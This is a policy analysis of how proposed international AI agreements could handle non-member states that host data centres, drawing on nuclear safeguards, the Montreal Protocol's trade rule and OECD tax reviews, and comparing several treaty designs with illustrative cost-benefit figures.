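The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements as of June 2025. Only India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the nuclear material, plants and other items under safeguards in those three states remained in peaceful use.

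That conclusion applies only to facilities that India, Israel and Pakistan have declared under their agreements. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament site run by Hiroshima Prefecture in Japan, the three states accept inspections only at those facilities. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and most experts believe that Israel has them, but the material for these weapons came from plants outside the agreements.

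Some of those plants had foreign suppliers that set too few conditions. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS on a promise of peaceful use, without IAEA inspections, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. France helped Israel build its reactor at Dimona on similar terms. Once a reactor is running, it's very hard to add a condition that the contract left out. In a 1988 resolution cited in a United Nations background paper (2025), IAEA members looked ahead to Israel placing all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, which it still has not done.

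India's shortage of uranium gave suppliers another chance to bargain for safeguards. After 1992, the main exporting countries, which coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, generally refused to sell to states that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had promised to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. Six of the 14 were already covered or due to be covered under earlier supply deals, so the new bargain added eight. India also brought into force an additional protocol (IAEA, 2023), an agreement that gives inspectors more information, though India's version is narrower than most.

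China, meanwhile, kept selling power reactors to Pakistan. China also had the IAEA inspect them, so Pakistan's civil plants stayed under safeguards, but Pakistan never had to make an offer like India's. A host state that can buy Huawei's chips would be in a similar position if American suppliers asked for more than Chinese suppliers did.

Reactors and chips also differ in how steadily they give suppliers leverage. A reactor runs for 40 years or more and keeps needing fuel, so its supplier has a reason to stay in contact and can withhold deliveries. A data centre can keep using its chips without further deliveries, but its operator will want better ones within a few years. A chip supplier's leverage therefore returns with each new order and is weak in between.

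### Taiwan, inspected without being a member

Taiwan's government lost its place in both the UN and the IAEA in 1971, when Beijing took over China's UN seat. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says Taiwan also ceased to be a party to the NPT. IAEA inspectors nevertheless continued to visit Taiwan.

The IAEA could inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants because of a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, explains on its page *IAEA* that American inspectors originally checked the plants under a 1955 nuclear cooperation agreement, and that the three-way agreement transferred this job to the IAEA. The commission dates the transfer to 1964 and NTI dates it to 1971, while the IAEA published *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* in March 1972. The 1964 date probably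 belongs to an earlier agreement that the later one replaced.

In 1998 Taiwan also accepted the wider checks of the additional protocol, through an exchange of letters between its regulator and the IAEA. Inspections now include unannounced visits. The IAEA handles the diplomatic problem in its statistics by counting 191 states and adding "Taiwan, China" in a footnote. The US nuclear cooperation agreement with Taiwan, which affirms support for IAEA safeguards, is formally between AIT and TECRO, the unofficial institutes the two sides use in place of embassies.

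Inspections alone might not have stopped Taiwan from developing a nuclear weapon, which it worked towards in secret while under safeguards. The United States forced it to shut down a research reactor in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for America. The United States had this leverage because Taiwan depended on it for nuclear fuel and defence.

The IAEA's arrangement with Taiwan is relevant to AI because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and many governments would not accept it as a fellow member state. The evaluation network could avoid the question of statehood by exchanging letters with a Taiwanese technical agency and listing it in a footnote. Taiwan's chip production figures would greatly help anyone trying to estimate where the chips went. But the IAEA took over inspections that Taiwan already accepted, while an AI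 body would have to persuade Taiwan to take part.

### The ozone treaty's trade rule

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and taken the parties' customers. The negotiators wrote Article 4 to prevent this.

The original text of UNEP's *Article 4*, part of the Montreal Protocol, gave parties a year from the treaty's entry into force to ban imports of listed ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty also could not export the chemicals to non-members. The parties were to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members too. The current text dates the first import ban to 1 January 1990 and has separate bans for chemicals added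 later.

The parties could trade as usual with a non-member if a meeting of the parties found that it was fully complying with the treaty's controls and had submitted data to show it. In 1992 they applied this exemption to Colombia, which joined the following year. An official note from the Global Atmosphere Division, a government office that dealt with the ozone rules, gives the deadlines for chemicals added by a 1990 amendment. Non-members had until 31 March 1993 to notify the treaty's secretariat of their compliance and send data. A country that had joined the treaty but neither ratified the amendment nor sent its data by 12 May would count as a non-member for those chemicals.

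Under the Montreal Protocol, each country reported how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. The treaty has no inspectors, but one country's reported exports can be checked against other countries' reported imports, and the parties later made import and export licences compulsory, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes. The exemption for non-members that complied also helped with trade law, under which rules are open to challenge if they treat two countries differently when they behave in the same way.

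### Why nearly everyone joined

About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. By September 2009 every UN member had joined, and it now has 198 parties, including the EU. Its ban on trading controlled substances with non-parties now applies only to countries that have yet to ratify an amendment.

The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade rule much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). In his account, the threat grew as membership did. A ban by a few countries is a nuisance, but a ban by most of a country's trading partners can cost it more than the phase-out would. Put roughly, joining pays if

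share of trade with members × trade at risk + aid > cost of the phase-out.

Suppose the phase-out costs a country 10 units and the ban could affect 20 units of its trade. Without aid, joining pays once members account for more than half of that trade. With 4 units of aid, it pays once they account for more than 30%. These figures are invented, but they show why early members matter so much, and how aid can persuade countries to join sooner, until the trade ban is enough to bring in the rest.

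Countries had reasons to join the Montreal Protocol besides its ban on trading CFCs with non-parties. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries pay to phase out ozone-depleting substances, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Substitutes for CFCs were also getting cheaper, and the evidence of damage was getting worse. Because all of this happened within a few years, it is difficult to say how many countries would have joined without the trade ban. Some people who work on newer treaties clearly think the ban was effective. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* urges negotiators of a plastics treaty to consider a complete ban on imports of plastics from non-parties.

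Trade restrictions on AI outputs would be harder to enforce than those on CFCs, which customs officers can find in a cylinder or a refrigerator. AI outputs are more like goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with a CFC solvent. The Montreal Protocol required its parties to consider banning such goods, and in 1993 they concluded that a ban was not feasible. Similarly, a translation or a piece of software looks the same whether the model that produced it ran on reported or unreported chips, and it doesn't pass through customs.

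The ozone regime also had an independent check that AI lacks, because CFCs can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned type, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Heat from a data centre reveals its size, but there is no physical evidence that other countries could measure to find out that a host state has left an incident out of its reports.

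The AI problem is easier in one respect, because a host state would only have to report figures on its data centres, whereas the ozone treaty required countries to give up an industry. A much smaller loss of trade might therefore be enough to persuade a state to take part, unless it badly wants to keep the figures secret.

### Tax reviews of places that had not joined

In 2000 the OECD named 35 jurisdictions as tax havens, then worked with those willing to change. (Tax officials say "jurisdiction" because some of these places, such as the British Virgin Islands, are not states.) According to the Addis Tax Initiative's *OECD Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes*, the forum that grew out of this work at first consisted of OECD countries and jurisdictions that had agreed to its transparency standards. It took its present form in 2009, after the G20 governments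 called for stronger action.

The Global Forum reviews its members and what the OECD calls "non-members that are relevant to its work". A financial centre is relevant if it could win business by staying secretive while its competitors open up. Members can propose a candidate, and the forum invites it to join. If it declines, the forum can review it anyway. Lebanon, for example, was not yet a member when the forum published a review of its laws in 2012.

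Reviewers from other jurisdictions, with staff from the forum's secretariat, send the financial centre a questionnaire and study its laws. They check whether it keeps records of who owns companies and bank accounts, whether its tax office can obtain them, and whether it passes them to foreign tax offices on request. They also ask those foreign tax offices how quick and useful the answers were. The reviewers normally visit, then discuss a draft report with other members before the forum publishes it. The rating has four grades: compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. If a non-member refuses to help, the reviewers can still work from its published laws and what its partners tell them.

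The pressure comes from governments and companies that read the ratings, since the forum itself cannot fine anyone. A bank may charge more to deal with a badly rated centre, or stop dealing with it, and governments can use the rating in their own blacklists. In July 2016, according to the tax news service RegFollower, the G20 asked for criteria to identify jurisdictions that were falling short of the standards. A rush of reforms followed, and the list published a year later contained only Trinidad and Tobago.

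### Results and resentment

In November 2013, the forum gave its first overall ratings to 50 jurisdictions. It rated 18 compliant, 26 largely compliant, two partially compliant and four non-compliant. Luxembourg, one of the four, had moved up to largely compliant within two years.

According to the OECD, members received more than 250,000 requests for information in the forum's first ten years, and nearly 70 jurisdictions changed their rules to end bank secrecy for tax purposes. Membership rose from 142 in June 2017 to 174 in the latest count. The OECD credits greater transparency and information exchange with helping to uncover at least €135 billion in extra revenue since 2009, about €48 billion of it in developing countries. The OECD produced these figures itself and has an interest in high ones. The revenue totals also include money that people declared voluntarily because they expected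 to be caught, a real effect but one that is hard to attribute to any one review.

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), by the economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman, found that after tax havens signed agreements to share information, tax evaders tended to move their deposits to havens that had no agreement with their home country instead of bringing the money home. AI companies could similarly rent chips in whichever host state reports least, although a large training run is harder to move than a bank deposit.

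Small financial centres complained from the start that rich countries had written the standards and then judged others by them. Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members known for bank secrecy, were not on the OECD's 2000 list of tax havens. In *Havens in a Storm* (2006), the political scientist Jason Sharman describes how small states used such inconsistencies to embarrass the OECD into softening its campaign. The OECD now says that all members of the Global Forum have an equal say in its priorities and work. That answers part of the complaint, but the forum's main standard already existed when newcomers joined. Many governments remained dissatisfied with the OECD's role in tax, and in November 2023 a UN committee voted 125 to 48 to start work on a UN tax convention.

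Outsiders may also face pressure that the forum does not control. In 2015 the European Commission published a list of jurisdictions that appeared on the blacklists of at least ten EU countries. The Bahamas Investor's *EU Commission's Announcement on Non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2015) reproduces a letter to the forum's members that calls it "very unfortunate" that the exercise looked like a new official list. National governments had used their own criteria, so a jurisdiction could do well in the forum's review and still appear on the EU's list. An AI body that rates host states would want to settle beforehand how its members will use the ratings.

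### The three methods compared

| | Item-specific nuclear safeguards | Ozone trade rule | Tax reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of leverage | Supply of reactors, fuel and equipment | Access to members' markets | Reputation with banks and investors; other governments' blacklists |
| What the outsider reports | Design, stocks, use and incidents at the plants covered | Production, imports and exports of each chemical | Its laws and practice; records that foreign tax offices request |
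| Who verifies | IAEA inspectors | The parties, using trade data; scientists, by measuring the air | Officials from other jurisdictions and the forum's staff |
| Cost to the outsider of cooperating | Inspections at those plants | The phase-out itself | New laws, more staff, and clients who wanted secrecy |
| Cost of refusing | No reactor or fuel from that supplier | Lost trade, growing as others join | A bad rating and lost business |
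| Main gap | Plants that the agreement does not name | Goods made with the chemicals but not containing them | Money that moves to places outside the exchange |

Nuclear safeguards worked where there were few suppliers and those suppliers agreed on what to demand. The ozone trade rule depended on officials being able to recognise the restricted good at the border, and on having enough members to make exclusion expensive. The tax reviews required neither of these conditions, but they did require financial centres to care about their reputation abroad.

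### Which conditions hold for AI

Chips come closest to meeting all three conditions. They have even fewer suppliers than the nuclear trade does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. Chips are also physical objects that an inspector can count, although smugglers have moved them in large numbers. Chip suppliers could copy the nuclear method almost directly by selling to a data centre only if it accepts checks by an international body that keeps the details confidential. American export conditions already use the same leverage, but the resulting information goes to exporters and the US government instead of an international body.

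Chip reporting would have the same gap as nuclear safeguards that cover only some of a country's facilities. A Gulf state could report every American chip in one building and fill the building next door with unreported Huawei chips. The first building would be like India's Tarapur reactors, which are under international safeguards, and the second like Israel's Dimona reactor, which is not. Outsiders could see both buildings from above, unlike some secret nuclear plants, but would have records only for the first.

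AI models meet the conditions only while the developer keeps them on its own machines and sells access. As the sole supplier, the developer can then close a customer's account, much as a uranium exporter can stop deliveries. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer has no further deliveries to withhold. Border controls fail even earlier, because a download looks like any other encrypted traffic. Developers have reputations to protect, but a host state may not be embarrassed by a foreign company's model running on its territory.

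Incident reports have no supplier, and there are no goods to stop at a border. A supplier could still attach a reporting duty to something the host wants, as the IAEA's circular does with its special reports. Otherwise, members would have to rely on reputation to encourage reporting. Reputation would probably matter more to Malaysia or the Emirates, which are competing for foreign customers, than to China, whose AI companies have a large market at home.

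Reviewers could rate states by how well they answer requests for information, which the tax reviewers learned by questioning foreign tax offices. This would be a better measure than the number of incidents a state reports, which would make the states that kept quiet look safest. When a hospital's government asks a host state who rented certain chips, it learns whether the state answers, how long that takes and whether the answer is useful. A reviewer could collect these experiences without entering a data centre or asking for secrets. But the tax forum had some 25,000 requests a year to judge from. If a host state received four requests about AI incidents in a year, one lost email would cut its response rate to 75%, so early reviews would have to describe each case and leave the grades until later.

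## Proposed AI agreements and their rules for states outside

People drafting an AI agreement can choose among the nuclear, ozone and tax methods before any state has joined or refused. Researchers published several designs for such agreements between 2023 and 2025, and none is in force. Because a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it, these designs mostly deal with outsiders by setting rules for how members treat them.

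### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the harshest rules. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until someone knows how to do it safely. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

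The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each party would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared buildings open to inspection. Within 120 days, it would give the coalition's technical body a register of these clusters, with their locations and chip numbers, and it would update the register every 90 days.

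A host state that stayed out would lose its supply of AI chips. Article I gives only parties access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and "Non-Parties are denied such access for the safety of the Parties". Under Article VI, a request to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party faces "a presumption of denial". Parties would also need the technical body's permission to sell a non-party any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. This rule covers the main processors in modern phones and laptops, and the draft doesn't indicate how readily the body would approve such sales.

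Companies in a non-member state could still rent chips in member states, where monitors would check what they were doing. The notes to Article VI suggest that members could ban rentals to non-parties or cut off their access to models over the internet.

The coalition would have to find out what was happening in the host state by other means. Under Article X, parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries. The Executive Council could ask the host for information, but the host would not have to answer or admit inspectors within 24 hours, as a party must when the Council calls for an inspection. Scher and colleagues expect chip makers' sales records to help, since even secret government projects have probably bought from traceable sellers at some point. But they estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China,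 so the records would have large gaps. An engineer who exposed a hidden data centre could claim asylum in a member state, along with family members.

Article XII of the draft allows action against a state developing superintelligence, "whether a Party or a non-Party". Except in an emergency, parties would start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the data centre. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, but a non-party host would have made no such promise, and the UN Charter's ban on the use of force would still protect it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would not accept that a training run is one.

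A host could also come under suspicion for fairly ordinary work. Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised development above its limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Members would have to show that any action was necessary and proportionate, but a non-member would have no say in that judgement.

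### The precedents in the appendix

Scher and colleagues list precedents for each article. For the chip ban they cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group, American chip controls, and CoCom, the committee through which Western governments withheld technology from the communist bloc during the Cold War. For the use of force they cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They also cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after the country left the NPT.

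They add that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work. The examples of force also fit non-members less well than they first appear, because Iran and Iraq were both parties to the NPT. India and Pakistan, which never joined, faced American sanctions after their 1998 nuclear tests, but the United States lifted most of the sanctions within about three years, and both countries kept their weapons.

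The draft also makes the agreement hard to leave. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its large chip clusters abroad or make them permanently unusable. A host state that joined would therefore give up more than a year or two of secrecy. For Taiwan, the draft suggests an arrangement like the one Taiwan has with the IAEA.

### Certifying states instead of companies

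*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would judge how well each state supervises AI on its territory. The design draws on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee their airlines, the International Maritime Organization sets standards for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force names states with weak controls on money laundering.

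The organisation would audit governments, and national regulators would oversee companies. A developer would show its test results and security arrangements to its own regulator. The regulator would then have to satisfy the organisation that it applied the international standards, probably by showing its laws, staffing and handling of past violations. Model weights and training methods would stay in the developer's country. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because they fear that states would use an international monitor to obtain the leading laboratories' technology.

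Members would use trade to put pressure on uncertified states. They would prohibit "the import of goods whose supply chains embody AI from non-IAIO-certified jurisdictions", and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states. In the hospital case, suppose that country B, where the data centre is located, is uncertified and the developer renting it is in a certified state. If the developer's product counts as embodying AI from B, the developer could lose its foreign customers by continuing to rent there. If it left to keep them, B would lose a tenant even if B exported nothing itself.

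Customs officers could not recognise such products, just as they could not recognise goods made with CFCs. Members might instead require developers to declare where they train and run their models, and check these declarations against the developers' cloud bills. A false declaration would at least leave a written record.

One option in the proposal is to make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually hope that others will bear the cost of sanctions, but under this rule a government that kept trading freely with uncertified states would risk losing its own certificate. Members could therefore drop the restrictions only by agreeing to do so together.

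The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a host could be certified while its military trained a dangerous model in a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues' draft would cover that model. But certification involves no threat of air strikes, and the organisation's board would include states without leading AI companies. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia would probably find that easier to accept than a two-member council.

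### Starting from the institutes that already exist

Belfield sets out a slower route in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new models, then build up their network by sharing data and doing joint research. International summits would turn the institutes' common practices into safeguards. Later, an International AI Agency would begin to monitor compliance and, in the last phase, try out data-centre inspections. By the end of 2026, the evaluation network had roughly reached the second phase, with joint tests and published methods but no monitoring.

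Non-members would benefit from the early phases without taking on any obligations. Belfield expects institutes to publish many test results with sensitive details removed, and the wider sessions of the AI summits have included China. The agency would have a duty to spread the benefits of AI as well as make it safer, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for atomic energy.

The penalty comes later, through a Secure Chips Agreement under which members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that did not meet the agency's safeguards. Members would reconsider if a state came into compliance. The restriction is much narrower than in Scher and colleagues' draft. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind, so a non-member's phones and laptops would be unaffected.

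*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also builds on the institutes. It proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits of any model above a compute threshold, and of its developer's security and management. A network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. A pause would also protect hospitals in non-member states. But the network would have authority only in member states, and a developer might try to move its training run to a non-member state.

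Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Safety Institute as acknowledging in 2024 that tests could not yet certify a system as safe, so a non-member could not prove its systems safe by passing tests. This is a reason to judge states by how they supervise AI, as Trager and colleagues suggest. A non-member would have to demonstrate its supervision over time.

The threshold determines which host states matter. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, with Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴. Belfield uses 10²⁶. A thousand H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would reach 10²⁴ in 12 days but take more than three years to reach 10²⁶. One server with eight H100s would reach 10²¹ in a day and a half, so at that threshold almost every country with a computer science department would matter as a host state.

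| | Scher and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets checked | Data centres, training runs and researchers | Governments, which check their own companies | Companies and large data centres |
| What data move | Chip registers and monitoring data, all of which the United States and China receive | Company data to the national regulator; evidence of supervision to the organisation | Safety policies and remote monitoring signals, later inspection results |
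| What a host loses by staying out | AI chips; other advanced chips without permission | Exports that embody AI; possibly chips | Large supplies of the best AI chips |
| Use of force against it | As a last resort | None proposed | None proposed |

### The host state's choice

A host state's government can compare what it would gain from an agreement with what it would give up. Roughly, it should join if

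information gained + access to chips and models + penalties avoided > compliance cost + secrecy lost + business attracted by lighter rules.

In this invented case, Country B has a large data centre and wants new chips for it. The figures are in millions of dollars a year. In the first column, members control the supply of all advanced AI chips. In the second, a rival outside the agreement also sells them.

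| | Members are the only suppliers | A rival also sells chips |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained | 10 | 10 |
| Access to chips and models | 120 | 50 |
| Penalties avoided | 20 | 20 |
| **Total gain from joining** | **150** | **80** |
| Compliance cost | 30 | 30 |
| Secrecy lost | 40 | 40 |
| Business attracted by lighter rules | 50 | 50 |
| **Total cost of joining** | **120** | **120** |
| B's decision | Join | Stay out |

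In the first case, B's decision depends on access to new chips, because without it B would gain only 30 from joining. Access is worth 120 because the chips would earn B that much and B can't get them elsewhere. In the second case, the rival's chips use more electricity for the same work but would still earn B 70 a year, so access through membership adds only 50. B would be indifferent to joining if the rival's chips earned it 30, so a supplier whose chips are a quarter as profitable is enough to remove B's reason to join.

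The first column probably understates the incentive a monopoly creates. B can offer lighter rules only to customers it has chips for, and it will lose those customers within a few years if it can't replace its old chips. A rival supplier would let B keep them.

Which column applies depends largely on whether China belongs to the agreement. Scher and colleagues have China and the United States lead it together, so Huawei would also have to refuse B. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, and in 2024 judged that China was years, if not decades, from an independent chip supply. That judgement looks less secure now that Huawei has filled a large data centre at Horinger with its own chips. China may still want to keep most of its chips at home, in which case B could in theory buy from a rival supplier but would have to wait a long time for delivery.

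In theory, threats can make up for members' lack of a monopoly. If B expected a 2% chance each year that members would destroy its $3 billion data centre, joining would avoid an expected loss of another 60. Its gain in the second column would rise from 80 to 140, enough to make it join. But B might instead hide the data centre or ask a nuclear-armed ally for protection. It might also doubt that the United States and China would ever agree on a strike.

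### Hosts with somewhere else to go

Penalties could push host states into a rival bloc. If the agreement's members were mostly American allies, China could offer chips, customers and a seat in WAICO to the hosts they had cut off. WAICO has no known requirement to disclose compute, so the agreement's members would then know less about those hosts than before.

Trager and colleagues' enforcement rule could make this worse. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner. If China stayed uncertified, Malaysia could get its own certificate only by restricting imports of Chinese goods that embody AI. A rule meant to draw in one country after another works only if the largest economies have joined or the restrictions are narrow.

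Belfield also acknowledges that critics could see his agreement as unfairly dividing states into those allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it, a charge they already make against the NPT. He expects that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips, might resent the limits. He replies that American export controls already restrict chips worldwide and that his agreement would at least give states a way to have the restrictions lifted. That argument was stronger for China than for the Emirates, which by July 2026 had won easier access to American chips without joining any safety body.

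Members could instead offer benefits in steps, so that a state hosting data centres could get some of them without full membership. A state that disclosed the location and size of its data centres might receive warnings about attacks that used them. If it also accepted audits, it might get chips with limits on how fast they can communicate with one another. Belfield suggests that members could export such chips to states they would not trust with ordinary ones. The chips could run existing models but would be hard to combine into a cluster for training a large new one.

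Scher and colleagues also propose a gradual version of their plan. In its second stage, the United States and China would tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres. Other countries could begin to disclose voluntarily, in a standard format, how many large data centres and models they had. A country hosting data centres could try this before deciding on the full agreement, and would learn how others handled its data.

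Once the rival was selling chips, B's cost of joining would exceed its gain by 40, and members would have to close that gap. Suppose that help from members halved B's compliance cost to 15, and that auditing its regulator instead of its data centre halved its loss of secrecy to 20. Joining would then cost B 85. If members also sent B warnings tailored to its own systems, raising the value of information to 20, its gain would be 90 and it would join without being threatened.

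### Small ministries and free warnings

Poorer states may want to cooperate but lack the staff. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, three eight-chip servers in one university building count as a cluster that the government must register. The government must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. If another party raises a concern, the government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. A ministry with three engineers could fail to meet these requirements even if it hid nothing. The coalition's regular budget would not add to the problem, because the members of the Executive Council would pay it.

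Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation they propose could monitor companies on behalf of any state that asked. Several small states could then share a team of specialists that none of them could afford alone. But foreign officials would learn about local companies, and the state might never build its own regulator. Members could reduce both problems by training local staff to take over after a few years. They could also exempt states whose computing clusters are too small for the training runs the agreement is meant to control.

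Sharing information with non-members also weakens their reason to join. In the last version of B's case, sharing everything would cut B's gain from joining from 90 to 70, below the cost of 85, so B would stay out. If members shared only urgent warnings, worth 4 to B, the gain would be 86, just enough for B to join. Members can therefore warn everyone of immediate danger without removing the reason to join, provided they keep routine reports and detailed test results for themselves.

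Scher and colleagues' draft allows something like this only in extreme cases. Article XIII lets the head of the technical body give detailed information to the public if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The break-in at the hospital would fall far short of that. An agreement could set a lower threshold by requiring members to warn any affected state, member or not, when an AI system threatened lives or essential services.

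Withholding such a warning to punish a government would mainly harm its citizens, who may have had no say in whether it joined. It would also make the members less safe, because the data-centre firm in B could have stopped the attack on the hospital if somebody had warned it.
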